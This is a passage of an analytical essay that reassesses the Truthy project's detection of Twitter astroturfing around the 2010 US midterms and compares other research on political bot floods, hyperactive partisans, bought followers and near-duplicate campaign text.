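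Copies of the same meme therefore probably appeared in both the training parts and the test part. This is inferred from the table, as the team did not describe the procedure in detail or name the Weka tool it used. Weka's standard tool, the *Resample* filter, would fit. By default it draws cases with replacement, so it can pick the same case repeatedly, and it returns as many cases as it received, which would explain why both tables add up to 366. If the team drew 171 truthy and 195 legitimate cases in this way and divided them at random, about 92 per cent of the truthy test cases would have had a copy in the training data, compared with 44 per cent of the legitimate ones.

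A classifier can recognise a copy of an example from its training data without having learned anything that applies to new examples. Weka's *Oversampling and Undersampling* (2019) tells users to set up resampling so that it doesn't change the test data.

The pattern of errors also points to copies. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for unbalanced data, explains that a classifier trained on balanced classes predicts the rare class more often. Balancing should therefore have helped Truthy's classifier catch more truthy memes but also made it raise more false alarms. AdaBoost's false positive rate stayed at 3.6 per cent (11 of 305 before balancing and 7 of 195 after), while the share of truthy cases it missed fell from 26 per cent to 3.5 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement was in the class with the most copies.

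In *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, Blagus and Lusa (2015) measured how much this mistake can inflate a score. They generated 1,000 cases, each described by ten random numbers, and arbitrarily assigned a tenth of the cases to a "rare" class. There was nothing to learn, so the correct AUC was 0.50. Their decision trees scored 0.80 when they copied the rare cases before dividing the data, but 0.50 when they divided the data first and copied only within the training part.

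The effect on real data varies. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, tested 15 medical imaging datasets and found that the AUC could rise by as much as 0.34, with larger errors where the classes were less balanced. Those datasets often had more features than cases, whereas Truthy had 366 cases and 31 features. The preterm-birth recordings that Vandewiele and colleagues studied in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) are a closer match, with 398 cases, 50 features and about seven common cases for every rare one. Demircioğlu puts the bias for those recordings at 3 to 10 per cent. With resampling, the accuracy of Truthy's AdaBoost classifier rose by 3.8 points and its AUC by 0.08, so copying alone could plausibly account for the whole gain.

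Resampling before dividing the data is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues took a random sample of published applications of SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial cases between real ones, and estimated that 37 per cent made this mistake.

The results without resampling, 92.6 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 0.91, are therefore the better guide to Truthy's performance, but even they may be a little high. Because one tweet can count towards several memes, one campaign could produce several truthy memes with much the same accounts and networks. Dividing the memes at random would put some of these in the training data and others in the test data, where the four features that identify accounts would have made them easier to recognise.

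A stricter test would hold back whole campaigns from training. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, ran such a test on a later network-based classifier, using ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.98 on new activity from campaigns it had trained on to 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns, mainly because it raised more false alarms. Vargas and colleagues also criticised Truthy's developers for using a small hand-labelled dataset and for not testing the system against legitimate groups that coordinate, such as members of a legislature.

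The Indiana team called its figures preliminary and wrote in the preprint that it needed more labelled memes "to achieve more meaningful classification results".

### Precision at other base rates

In the test set, one meme in six was truthy. A working system would face a different mixture, and its precision would change with it. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and b the base rate,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

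The table below applies AdaBoost's error rates without resampling (r = 73.8 per cent and f = 3.6 per cent) to 10,000 memes.

| Share truthy | Truthy memes | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% (test set) | 1,667 | 1,230 | 301 | 80% |
| 8.3% (first random round) | 833 | 615 | 331 | 65% |
| 1% | 100 | 74 | 357 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 360 | 2% |

The 8.3 per cent row is the best estimate for the memes that Truthy stored in autumn 2010, because the first-round memes were a random selection. About a third of the flags would have been wrong, though that share could be somewhat lower because the test set contained so many difficult legitimate memes. The 1 per cent row would apply if the system watched a broader range of topics or a quieter period, and five flags in six would then be wrong. The false positive rate is uncertain because it rests on 11 mistakes. Its confidence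 interval of 2.0 to 6.3 per cent would put precision in the 1 per cent row between about 11 and 27 per cent.

Even if the resampled results were sound, they would not solve this problem. With their recall of 96.5 per cent and the same false-alarm rate, precision would be only 21 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent.

Axelsson had made the same point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he argued that the false alarm rate, rather than the share of attacks detected, limits how well such software performs. Truthy's results support this. At a base rate of 1 per cent, catching every truthy meme would raise precision from 17 to 22 per cent, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 29 per cent. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to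 fall to about 0.75 per cent, roughly a fifth of what the team measured.

The AUC does not reflect any of this, because it does not depend on the base rate. Ratkiewicz and colleagues called it an appropriate measure for unbalanced classes, which is fair in one respect, because a program that always answers "legitimate" scores only 0.5. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates and judging it by the harm a false alarm would do. For Truthy, a precision of 65 per cent would be quite useful if a researcher checked every flag before anyone acted on it, but poor if the site published the flags as verdicts on people's political speech.

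### The strongest features

The team ranked the features by chi-squared, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with the labels. Calculating it involves dividing the memes into groups by the feature's value, such as low and high mean edge weight, and counting the truthy and legitimate memes in each group. These counts are compared with the counts expected if the feature were unrelated to the labels and every group had the same share of truthy memes. Chi-squared is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The ranks below are averages over the ten rounds of cross-validation.

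| Feature | Chi-squared | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean edge weight | 230 | 1.0 |
| Mean strength | 204 | 2.0 |
| Number of arrows | 188 | 4.3 |
| Skew of out-degree | 185 | 4.4 |
| Standard deviation of in-strength | 183 | 5.1 |
| Skew of out-strength | 184 | 5.1 |
| Skew of in-strength | 180 | 6.7 |
| Size of the largest component | 177 | 8.1 |
| Skew of in-degree | 174 | 9.6 |
| Standard deviation of out-degree | 168 | 11.5 |

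All ten describe the network. The list includes no mood scores or visitors' clicks, which supports the team's original idea that how a message spreads reveals more than its wording.

Some of the ten features overlap, however. Mean strength, for example, is the mean edge weight multiplied by the number of arrows per account, so the top two features overlap heavily. The chi-squared ranking also doesn't show whether truthy memes scored higher or lower than legitimate ones on a feature such as the number of arrows, which ranks third.

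The chi-squared scores in the feature ranking are suspiciously high for the original 366 memes. Mean edge weight alone scores 230 against the labels, while the predictions AdaBoost made without resampling score 193. It would be odd for one feature to score higher than the classifier that uses it, so the team may have ranked the features on resampled data too. The comparison is rough, because the classifier had to predict memes it had not seen and the ranking did not.

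Mean edge weight ranked first in every round, partly because the labelling instructions told reviewers to look for users who repeatedly replied to and retweeted each other, which edge weight measures directly. The result shows that software can apply the reviewers' criterion on a large scale, but it is not independent evidence that real astroturf has high edge weights. That would require labels from another source, such as the identities of the account holders.

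The team was surprised by its high scores and attributed them partly to the many truthy memes that were failed attempts to start a cascade. Hardly anyone had responded to these, so their networks consisted of isolated posts or a few small components and were easy to classify. The team acknowledged that when a campaign succeeds in drawing in ordinary users, its network becomes indistinguishable from an organic one, and concluded that detection has to come early. The scores therefore apply mostly to campaigns that had not yet persuaded many people, and the classifier would probably have done worse on successful ones.

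Failed campaigns may also explain why, contrary to the team's expectation, some truthy memes had many injection points with few or no connections between them. If a campaign catches on, a few original posts lead to many retweets, but if nobody responds, the operators may keep posting, and each attempt adds an injection point. Truthy memes could then have very few or very many injection points, with ordinary conversations in between.

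AdaBoost with stumps is badly suited to such a pattern. Each stump only separates high counts from low ones on a single feature, so it takes at least two to mark off a middle range. The algorithm can add a vote for "many injection points" to a vote for "small components", but it can't give extra weight to the two occurring together, which was the combination the team had noticed. A two-level decision tree could have done so.

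The team's definition of the feature also changed. In the preprint, the software counts injection points only in the largest connected component. A hundred isolated bot posts would then add almost nothing to the count, and truthy memes could well have had few injection points, as the team had predicted. The 2011 paper leaves out this restriction, so all hundred posts would count.

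## What Truthy found in the 2010 midterms and what it missed

The Indiana team published four examples of truthy memes from the 2010 campaign, and it relied heavily on people to find them. According to Kleiner (2010), in *Bogus Grass-Roots Politics on Twitter*, published on election day, 2 November, the team followed up tips from Twitter users and looked for memes whose use had suddenly jumped, then mapped how the accounts involved were connected. Bruno Gonçalves, a member of the team, said in the article that they were still working on software that would pick out suspicious content from network structure alone. So although researchers could find these campaigns with Truthy's data and drawings, the examples don't show that the classifier would have found them by itself.

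### Two pairs of accounts

Many conservatives used the hashtag #ampat. *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (Conover, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2012) lists it among the tags that often appeared with the conservative #tcot but not with the progressive #p2. Ratkiewicz and colleagues became suspicious because two accounts, @CSteven and @CStevenTucker, drove its bursts of activity. One user controlled both and posted the same tweets from each, more than 41,000 in all. The team said the user was apparently trying to make it seem that more people were tweeting.

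This is the weakest of the four examples. Astroturfing requires concealment, and the two names are so alike that an attentive reader could have guessed that one person ran both accounts. The hashtag was also genuine, and most of the people who used it presumably had no connection to him.

The evidence against @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25 is stronger. Neither account disclosed who owned it, and Science News reported that they were created within ten minutes of each other. @PeaceKaren_25 sent over 10,000 tweets in four months, almost all in support of several Republican candidates. @HopeMarie_25 posted nothing original. It retweeted all of @PeaceKaren_25's tweets, along with those of the same candidates, and promoted the same websites. Discover's *Follow the “Truthy” Tweets to Find Twitter's Political Spammers* pointed out that a very thick band joins the two accounts in Truthy's drawing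 of the network. For a time, a Google search for "gopleader" returned their tweets on the first page.

That search term came from gopleader.gov, the website of John Boehner, then the House Republican minority leader. The team published the link as a separate example of a truthy meme because the same two accounts were promoting it, so two of the four examples came from a single pair of accounts. The site was real, and anyone might have had an honest reason to link to it. The label described how part of the link's traffic arose and was not a claim about Boehner's conduct.

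### The campaign against Chris Coons

Delaware residents noticed the campaign against Chris Coons, the Democratic candidate for the state's US Senate seat, before the researchers did. They had set up the hashtag #netde for local conversation, and out-of-state political tweets were swamping it. A local blog post, *Yes, Delaware, There Is A Tea Party Twitter Bot Network* (2010), describes the same allegations reappearing every day or so in almost the same words. When residents challenged the accounts repeating them, a few answered as real people, but most did not reply.

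One user sent the researchers a handful of suspicious tweets. Ratkiewicz and colleagues traced where the memes in those tweets had entered Twitter and found about ten bot accounts that had posted thousands of tweets linking to freedomist.com. One tweet claimed that Coons used tax money to attend dinners and fashion shows. The team traced most of the accounts to the person who ran the website.

The bots also mentioned the same few popular users in a coordinated way, so that each target would seem to hear the news from several people and might pass it on. *The O'Donnell Machine* (2010), a post on the partisan blog Delaware Liberal, relays Gonçalves's statement that each bot had hundreds and sometimes thousands of followers, who retweeted its messages. The nine accounts in the Coakley case, by contrast, were only hours old and had to send replies to strangers.

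The tip about Coons was more useful than all 304 clicks on the website's "truthy" button because its sender had picked out particular tweets, while visitors could click without giving a reason. People in Delaware were also well placed to notice when strangers took over a local hashtag.

Twitter had suspended @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25 by 27 October, when *Twitter tool roots out disguised mass postings* (Giles, 2010) described the project. Twitter later suspended many of the other accounts in the team's cases and shut down two more bot networks that Truthy had detected. The team did not say whether the #ampat and Coons accounts were among those suspended. All four published examples favoured Republicans, and critics later accused the project of political bias.

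### Organic networks that look similar

For comparison, the team published four networks that it judged legitimate. One came from a joke about Barack Obama and income tax, which many people had retweeted from a single popular user. The network is shaped like a star, with that user in the middle and arrows running out to the other accounts. Ratkiewicz and colleagues also list star-like shapes among the signs of a truthy meme, so the shape alone doesn't show whether a meme is legitimate. The number of retweets each arrow represents is more informative, since most people retweet a joke only once, whereas a single arrow represents thousands of retweets by @HopeMarie_25.

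Another legitimate network formed around the hashtag #Truthy, which the NPR radio programme *Science Friday* had started as an experiment. Although one organisation was behind it, as in an astroturf campaign, the team presumably counted the network as legitimate because real people took up the hashtag and nobody hid its origin.

A slogan can also reach a national audience without any fake accounts. During the 2010 campaign, several major news organisations picked up a tweet that read "Stimulus $ for coke monkeys", about a study of decision-making in drug-addicted macaques. Ratkiewicz and colleagues concluded that it had grown organically from the attention of thousands of users. The Republican senators Tom Coburn and John McCain openly promoted the same theme in an August 2010 report, which, according to PolitiFact, ranked "Monkeys Get High For Science" 28th among 100 stimulus projects they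 objected to. Even if the senators supplied the idea, the tweet was not astroturf, because nobody had faked the number of people repeating it.

### Disguises that the network features missed

The operators of the Coons bots added different hashtags to duplicate tweets and meaningless endings to the links. Ratkiewicz and colleagues explain that many link-shortening services ignored these endings, so a hundred different addresses could open the same page. Truthy treated each address as a separate meme. A hundred tweets with a hundred different endings would have produced a hundred link memes of one tweet each, none of which would have reached the threshold of five sightings an hour.

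Disguising the link addresses did not hide the wording of the messages, and the Coons meme in the team's published drawing is a phrase. An operator who also varied the wording would have escaped matching by phrase too. Following every link to the page it opened would have exposed the disguised addresses, but no measure of the network's shape could have.

The operators of one of the two networks that Twitter shut down disguised their automated accounts in another way, by posting snippets of newswire text between the links they were promoting. Anyone who opened one of these accounts would have seen what looked like an ordinary news feed. Truthy's features described one meme at a time, so the filler tweets never entered the promoted link's network and could not be used as evidence against it. To detect the copying, the software would have had to examine everything an account posted.

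### Why a successful campaign is harder to detect

Few of the truthy memes the team found had grown explosively. Many had failed to spread widely, which made them easier for the classifier to detect. The team conceded that when a campaign succeeds, its pattern of spread becomes "indistinguishable from an organic one".

An example using mean edge weight, the classifier's strongest feature, shows why. If @HopeMarie_25 retweeted @PeaceKaren_25 10,000 times and nobody else joined in, the network would have one arrow and a mean edge weight of 10,000. If 10,000 ordinary users also retweeted @PeaceKaren_25 once each, the network would have 10,001 arrows with a total weight of 20,000, and the mean would drop to about 2.

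"Indistinguishable" is too strong for this example, because the heavy arrow is still in the data. Recording the largest single edge weight would have revealed it, but none of the team's 31 features did so. One feature, the highest in-strength, would stay at 10,000, but a politician whom 10,000 people each mentioned once would have the same score. The team's conclusion fits the Coakley bomb better, because its network had no heavy arrow even before the retweets began.

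The team also could not count the successful campaigns it had missed. If thousands of sincere people had joined a campaign, the reviewers would probably have labelled its meme legitimate, and the classifier would have learned to do the same.

Early detection was therefore essential, but Truthy saw only a sample of tweets, and a small campaign could easily fall below its threshold.

### What the sample left out

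Conover and colleagues, from the same group, reported that the gardenhose carried about 10 per cent of all tweets between September 2010 and January 2011. That may be a little high for the weeks before the election. According to Sreenivasan's *Evan Williams Explains New Twitter Interface* (2010), users were sending nearly 90 million tweets a day in mid-September. Truthy's average of 6.9 million a day was 7.7 per cent of that.

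The table shows how likely a meme was to appear in the sample at least five times in a given hour, if each tweet had the same independent chance of selection.

| Tweets an hour on Twitter | 10% sample | 7.7% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 2% |
| 50 | 57% | 34% |
| 100 | 98% | 89% |
| 404 (the Coakley bomb) | over 99% | over 99% |

A campaign that sent 20 tweets an hour throughout Truthy's 44 days of data collection would have produced about 21,000 tweets, 23 times as many as the Coakley accounts sent. Even in a 10 per cent sample, at least five of its tweets would have appeared in only about one hour in 23. Truthy would have stored fragments of the campaign, and the resulting network might have been too sparse to judge. Truthy was therefore better at detecting sudden bursts than steady repetition, although repetition over weeks may be just as useful to someone who wants to make an opinion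 seem common.

Slow campaigns could still get into the database, because the software stored a tweet if any one of its memes was active. An operator who added a busy hashtag such as #tcot to every tweet would have made the campaign more visible to the researchers. This may be how they found @PeaceKaren_25, which posted 10,000 tweets in four months, an average of only about 3.5 an hour. The account may also have posted in bursts, or a user may have reported it.

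### Authorship, truth and persuasion

A diffusion network shows which accounts passed on a message but not who runs them. In 2012, Menczer still suspected, but did not know, that @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25 were bots. Science News noted that some people also use that word for duplicate accounts run by one person. The team learned more about the Coons accounts, but knowing who owned a website does not reveal whether anyone else had paid or instructed the owner. The Delaware blog post nevertheless blamed "the Christine O'Donnell campaign". O'Donnell, Coons's Republican opponent, had cited freedomist.com as a source in a televised debate, which suggests that she or her staff read the site but not that they directed the bots.

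Kleiner also claimed more than the published cases support when he wrote that political campaigns and special-interest groups were using "scores of fake Twitter accounts". The four examples involve about 14 accounts, and the team did not link any of them to a candidate's organisation. The other two networks may have raised the total to scores, but the team did not publish how large they were or who owned them.

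Truthy's software did not check whether a message was true. The Delaware blogger wrote that others had independently refuted the allegations against Coons, but the shape of the network could not have shown that. The group later drew an analogy with spam in Indiana University's *The Truth about Truthy* (2014): an email that someone sends to a million addresses at once is probably spam, whether or not its content is true. The team classed the link to gopleader.gov as truthy even though it led to a genuine website. The monkey slogan spread organically, but politicians later stretched the story into a misleading charge. PolitiFact examined a claim that Senator Bill Nelson had voted for a study of monkeys on cocaine. He had voted for a stimulus bill that funded scientific research in general.

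The team did not measure whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. Bernardo Huberman, who studied social computing at HP Labs, doubted that they achieved much. He told Kleiner that influencing opinion meant reaching millions of people rather than a few thousand, and that in his own research on films, the studios' Twitter campaigns had been largely ineffective compared with honest mass opinion. The film research is only indirect evidence, because people may discount a studio's advertising more than the apparent views of fellow voters.

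Menczer replied that astroturfing could bring like-minded readers out to vote, discourage opponents or sway the undecided, and that it cost almost nothing. For the price of one television advertisement, he said, a campaign could pay ten people to do it full time. The low cost explains why someone would try astroturfing despite poor odds, but it doesn't show that it works. Science News mentioned a study that gives some support to his argument about turnout. It found that Facebook users were more likely to vote after they saw the names and pictures of friends who had voted. Those were real friends, however, and the Indiana team had no comparable evidence on whether invented strangers could influence voters.

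## Floods, hyperactive partisans and bought followers

Truthy's developers looked for messages whose popular support someone had faked. Other researchers of the same period defined manipulation differently. Some studied junk tweets that buried a conversation, while others studied users who relentlessly repeated one side's views, apparently bought followers, or near-identical text from many accounts. These definitions led them to different evidence, some of which was available only to Twitter.

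### The flood after Russia's 2011 election

In early December 2011, Russians protesting the results of a parliamentary election shared news under the hashtag #триумфальная, named after Triumfalnaya Square in Moscow. Ferran (2011), in *How to Stop a Twitter Revolution*, describes a young man in Moscow who searches for the tag to find where protesters are gathering. He gets hundreds of unrelated or angrily pro-government tweets, one of which calls an opposition leader a "headless freak".

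Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, call this tactic message dilution. Automated accounts post conflicting or incomprehensible tweets under a hashtag that real users have adopted, until the real conversation is hard to find. A flooder only has to post more than everyone else and, unlike an astroturfer, doesn't need readers to believe the fake accounts are people. The Russian attackers did some of both, mixing partisan jeers with gibberish.

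The researchers started with everyone who used #триумфальная on 5 and 6 December. They added the other hashtags those users had posted and dropped any with fewer than 1,500 participants. This left 20 hashtags and 46,846 accounts, of which they classed 25,860 as bots. The bots posted 440,793 tweets over the two days, at a peak rate of 1,846 a minute. Each bot averaged only about 17 tweets, fewer than many sincere protesters must have sent, so a limit on each account's posting rate would not have stopped the flood. The flood would also have been hard to detect with Truthy, which classified whole memes, because thousands of real people used these hashtags alongside thousands of bots.

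### What Twitter's private records added

Twitter's own spam filter had suspended 24,203 of the accounts by the time of the study. The researchers found the other 1,657 using Twitter's internal records, which included each account's email address and the IP addresses its operator had used to register and log in.

Almost all the bots (99.5 per cent) had their own address at mail.ru, a Russian email provider. Their usernames, real names and email addresses followed four patterns. Whoever created them registered them in bursts, usually one pattern at a time, while ordinary registrations arrived at a steady rate. When the researchers searched a year of mail.ru registrations for the same patterns, they found 975,283 matching accounts. Twitter had suspended only a fifth of these. Four fifths had no tweets, friends or followers, although they had existed for months, so a detector that relied on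 behaviour would have had no activity to analyse.

The researchers checked 150 of the matches by hand and found that 4 per cent were mistakes. At that rate, the patterns would have matched about 39,000 ordinary accounts, too many for Twitter to suspend every match without further checks.

The attack used only about 3 per cent of this pool. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the attackers had probably bought their accounts from a business that registered them in bulk. The attackers then made the accounts follow one another. The median bot had 122 followers, and 85 per cent of a typical bot's followers were other accounts in the attack. Some of these links dated from May 2011, when 4,215 of the accounts posted for the first time, mocking an anti-corruption blogger. These accounts had no real followers, so presumably nobody noticed the posts. The researchers took the early links as evidence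 that one party controlled all the accounts.

Among legitimate users, 56 per cent of logins came from Russia, compared with 1 per cent among the bots. The bots' logins came from all over the world, most often from Japan, so the attackers were probably using hijacked computers or services that relay traffic. A Russian login was therefore strong evidence that an account was genuine. Since 44 per cent of legitimate logins also came from abroad, a foreign login was only weak evidence that an account was a bot.

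A blacklist of addresses known for email spam and malware was less informative. It contained 39 per cent of the bots' addresses but also 21 per cent of the legitimate users'. If the two groups had used equal numbers of addresses, about a third of the blacklisted ones would have belonged to legitimate users.

The login locations can also be used to check the labels. Twitter's filter penalised frequent posting to many hashtags, so it could have suspended some real activists. If those activists had logged in from Russia as often as other legitimate users, they could account for at most about 2 per cent of the logins labelled as bots', because a larger share would have pushed the proportion of those logins coming from Russia above 1 per cent. The Indiana team had no comparable outside evidence for its hand-made labels.

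### How search ranking weakened the flood

Twitter's search had two modes. Real-time mode listed the newest tweets first, so anyone who posted fast enough could fill the page. In relevance mode, the default, the ranking also depended on how popular a tweet was and whether its author shared connections and interests with the person searching.

During the attack, users made about 1.1 million relevance searches and 233,000 real-time searches for the affected hashtags. Thomas and colleagues found that relevance searches returned 53 per cent fewer bot tweets than real-time searches, and 64 per cent fewer among the five most recent results, which appeared at the top of the page.

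These figures are relative, so if half of the real-time results came from bots, nearly a quarter of the relevance results would too. People who wanted to know where a crowd was gathering had the most reason to use real-time mode, which gave no protection.

### Five floods seen from outside

Verkamp and Gupta (2013), in *Five Incidents, One Theme*, compared five spam floods from 2011 and 2012: two related to China and one each in Syria, Russia and Mexico. They looked for signs common to all five, but most signs varied too much. According to the summary in casilli.fr's *Spamming social media to mute political dissent* (2013), many spam accounts posted in hourly peaks, which suggests scripts, but those in Mexico and Russia tended to follow the daily rhythm of human users. Spam tweets got fewer retweets than ordinary ones, except in Syria. In three of the incidents, the spam swamped the activists'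 messages.

In all five floods, the operators had registered the accounts in blocks and used software to generate the usernames. Almost 85 per cent of the names were 15 characters long, the maximum Twitter allowed, and many consisted of a first name, a surname and random digits. Verkamp and Gupta had no IP addresses, so they could not check whether the operators had registered the accounts from computers around the world. But the registration and naming patterns they found resemble those in the Russian study, which suggests that outsiders could recover part of what Twitter's private records showed.

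Flooding continued after these early cases. In 2022, The Washington Post's *Twitter grapples with Chinese spam obscuring news of protests* reported a similar problem on Twitter, which had by then drastically cut the team that dealt with propaganda.

### Hyperactive partisans

*#bias* (Lumezanu, Feamster and Klein, 2012) looked for people rather than bots. It defined propagandists as users who "consistently express the same opinion or ideology", which would include many committed voters. *Four Telltale Signs of Propaganda on Twitter*, Georgia Tech's account of the study, uses the milder word "hyperadvocates" and says the term does not imply malicious intent.

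The researchers collected nearly 100,000 tweets with the hashtags #nvsen, for the 2010 Senate race in Nevada, and #debtceiling, for the 2011 debate over the US government's borrowing limit. They started from users whose politics were known, such as public figures, and used retweets to sort other users into clusters with similar views. A hyperadvocate was someone who mostly retweeted members of the same cluster. Compared with more neutral users, these people stood out in four ways:

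- They sent many tweets in short periods.
- They retweeted a lot and wrote little themselves.
- They retweeted others' messages quickly.
- They posted the same or nearly the same message at the same time as users with whom they had no obvious connection.

The second sign partly reflects how the hyperadvocates were selected, since only people who retweeted could qualify. The first three signs also fit many sincere enthusiasts. Someone watching a candidates' debate may retweet dozens of favourite commentators within seconds and write nothing original. But a hired writer who posted five thoughtful remarks a day would show none of the four signs.

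The fourth sign is the most relevant to astroturfing because independent people rarely post the same sentence at the same moment. But sincere volunteers who paste prewritten tweets, as Patriot Action's apparently did, could produce the same pattern.

Lumezanu and colleagues compared partisans with more neutral users, so their results show how intense partisans behave on Twitter, whatever their motives. Researchers would need to compare paid and unpaid users who were equally partisan to find out whether the signs identify hired propagandists. Lumezanu and colleagues presented the signs only as a possible starting point for detection.

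The signs also varied between the two debates. The Nevada debate had fewer users, but a larger share of them posted heavily. Advocacy in the debt-ceiling debate relied more on widespread retweeting of people who posted little. A volume threshold that worked in Nevada could therefore have missed much of the activity in the debt-ceiling debate.

The researchers captured about 80 per cent of the relevant tweets by following only two hashtags. Capturing a large share is important for the fourth sign. If tweets enter a sample independently, an 80 per cent sample contains both tweets in a duplicate pair 64 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a 10 per cent sample like Truthy's.

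### Mitt Romney's new followers

Buying followers inflates a politician's apparent audience without spreading any message. It produces no retweets or mentions, so a diffusion network like Truthy's would not show it.

In July 2012, the Twitter account of Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, gained 141,000 followers in two days. It had been gaining 2,000 to 5,000 a day, according to the Benton Institute's summary of an *Atlantic* article, *Statistical Probability That Mitt Romney's New Twitter Followers Are Just Normal Users*. Devin Gaffney and Alexander Furnas, master's students at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the article and examined how many followers each new follower had, as a sign of whether other people found the account worth reading. Gaffney told Science News that most methods looked at what a suspicious account did, whereas theirs looked at how other people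 reacted to it.

The Aperiodical's *Gaffe Theory* (2012) quotes the method and results of an analysis of Mitt Romney's new followers. The analysts compared a random sample of 1,000 of his 150,000 newest followers with new followers of the 20 accounts closest to his in size, then did the same for Barack Obama.

| | Romney | Accounts of Romney's size | Obama | Accounts of Obama's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
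| New followers with fewer than two followers | 26.9% | 9.6% | not quoted | not quoted |
| Median number of followers | 5 | 27 | 7 | 6 |

Romney's new followers were clearly unusual for an account of his size, while Obama's were not. But Obama had 18 million followers, and the new followers of accounts that large had a median of only 6 followers themselves, almost as few as Romney's new followers had. Perhaps people new to Twitter began by following the most famous accounts. A presidential candidate might attract more of these newcomers than other accounts of the same size, which could explain part of the difference, but it could hardly explain Romney's gain of 141,000 followers in two days.

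The 26.9 per cent is not an estimate of how many followers were fake. If every fake had fewer than two followers and the remaining new followers resembled the comparison group, about 19 per cent would have been fake. *Fake Twitter Followers*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News, says the technology firm Barracuda Labs found that most of the new followers were probably fake. Both results could be right if many of the fakes had a few followers each. A simple test for unpopular accounts would have missed the Russian bots, which had a median of 122 followers. Gaffney and Furnas pointed out that they compared whole distributions, which could also reveal an unusual number of fakes with more followers.

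The article's headline misstated the result by giving a 0 per cent probability that Romney's new followers were "just normal users". The test's p-value, which rounded to 0.0000, was the chance of finding so large a difference if those followers had come from the same population as the comparison group's. It ruled out chance as an explanation for the difference, but it was not the probability that a particular follower, or the whole group, was real.

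The test also could not show who was responsible. Gaffney and Furnas did not accuse the campaign and noted that someone might have bought the followers to embarrass Romney. Fox News' *Fake followers newest ploy, accusation in politics* reported that Romney's digital director, Zac Moffatt, denied buying them. Perhaps nobody bought them for Romney, since bot operators sometimes make their bots follow famous people automatically.

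### Near-duplicate text

In *Content-Driven Detection of Campaigns in Social Media*, Lee, Caverlee and Cheng (2011) looked for tweets that made the same "talking points" in similar words. They wanted to allow for small changes in wording, whereas changing a single word was enough to escape Truthy's phrase matching.

The method divides each tweet into shingles, which are overlapping runs of four words, and counts how many shingles two tweets share. The usual measure of similarity, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of shared shingles by the number of different shingles in the two tweets together. Lee, Caverlee and colleagues (2013), in *Campaign Extraction from Social Media*, illustrate it with two tweets of the same headline about the iPad, one of which adds the name of a newspaper. The tweets have 18 and 15 shingles and share 11, so their Jaccard coefficient is

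11 / (18 + 15 − 11) = 0.5

This score is low for nearly identical messages, so the researchers divided by the number of shingles in the shorter tweet instead, which gives 11 / 15 = 0.73. On a set of 1,912 tweets in which two judges had found 298 matching pairs, this change raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.88. But a tweet that copies a message to mock it can score as highly as one that repeats it sincerely. John Carney's "Wow! Political Tweetbots!", for example, would probably have matched the Coakley bots' own tweets.

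The software then links every pair of tweets whose similarity exceeds a threshold and looks for groups. The researchers tried three rules on the same 1,912 tweets, in which the judges had found 11 campaigns.

| Rule | Campaigns found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: a chain of links joins all the tweets | 12 | 0.962 |
| Strict: every tweet links to every other | 12 | 0.906 |
| Cohesive: most of the possible links exist | 11 | 0.963 |

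The loose and cohesive rules did equally well on this small test, in which no campaign had more than eight tweets. But on 1.5 million tweets from the first week of October 2010, the loose rule put 61,691 tweets into one group, because tweet A resembled B, B resembled C, and so on until the subject had changed. The strict rule took about seven days to run and split campaigns into overlapping pieces. Two of its largest groups had 400 tweets each and shared 399. The cohesive rule took a seventh of the time and broke the group of 61,691 into 609 parts.

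The groups it found were mostly commercial or harmless. The largest contained 560 advertisements for *Iron Man 2* from 34 accounts. Others consisted of automatic posts from applications, appeals for breast cancer research, and 153 retweets of Justin Bieber by 153 fans. The researchers sorted the campaigns into spam, promotion, template, news and celebrity. They had no political category, although they had cited astroturfing as a reason for the work and collected the data a month before the midterms. Political tweets were rare. At the rate in Truthy's data, only about 6,000 of the 1.5 million tweets would have been political.

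Lee and colleagues noticed that spam and promotion campaigns tended to have many messages per account, while fans usually posted once each. This distinction depends on the operators using few accounts. If the bots in the Russian flood were equally active, a 1 per cent sample of tweets would have included about 4,400 of their tweets from some 4,100 accounts, making them look much like Bieber's fans by this measure.

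For the 2013 paper, the researchers also compared users by everything they had posted. They measured the similarity of two users as

0.95n + 0.05(N − n)

where N is the number of matching pairs of tweets and n is the number of different tweets involved, counted for whichever user has fewer. If one of Ann's tweets matches ten of Ben's, the score is only 1.4. If ten of her tweets each match a different one of his, it is 9.5. The formula thus favours pairs of users who share a series of messages over those who have one slogan in common.

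In a set of 90,046 users, a threshold of 3.8 produced 62 campaigns, of which 42 per cent were spam. Raising the threshold to 9.5 cut the total to 28 and increased the spam share to 65 per cent, but it also reduced the number of spam campaigns found from about 26 to 18. Nearly a third of the 28 were still application templates, which make sincere users post identical text.

Later researchers used other features of what accounts posted. In *Content-based features predict social media influence operations* (2020), Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues found that such features could distinguish known influence operations from random samples of American users, which they attributed to the operations' industrial production of posts. However, their classifiers needed examples from campaigns already identified.

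### Private and public evidence

Most of these signals have innocent explanations, whether or not the public can see them.

| Evidence | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logins from abroad | Twitter | Emigrants and foreign supporters |
| Patterns in email addresses | Twitter | Coincidence |
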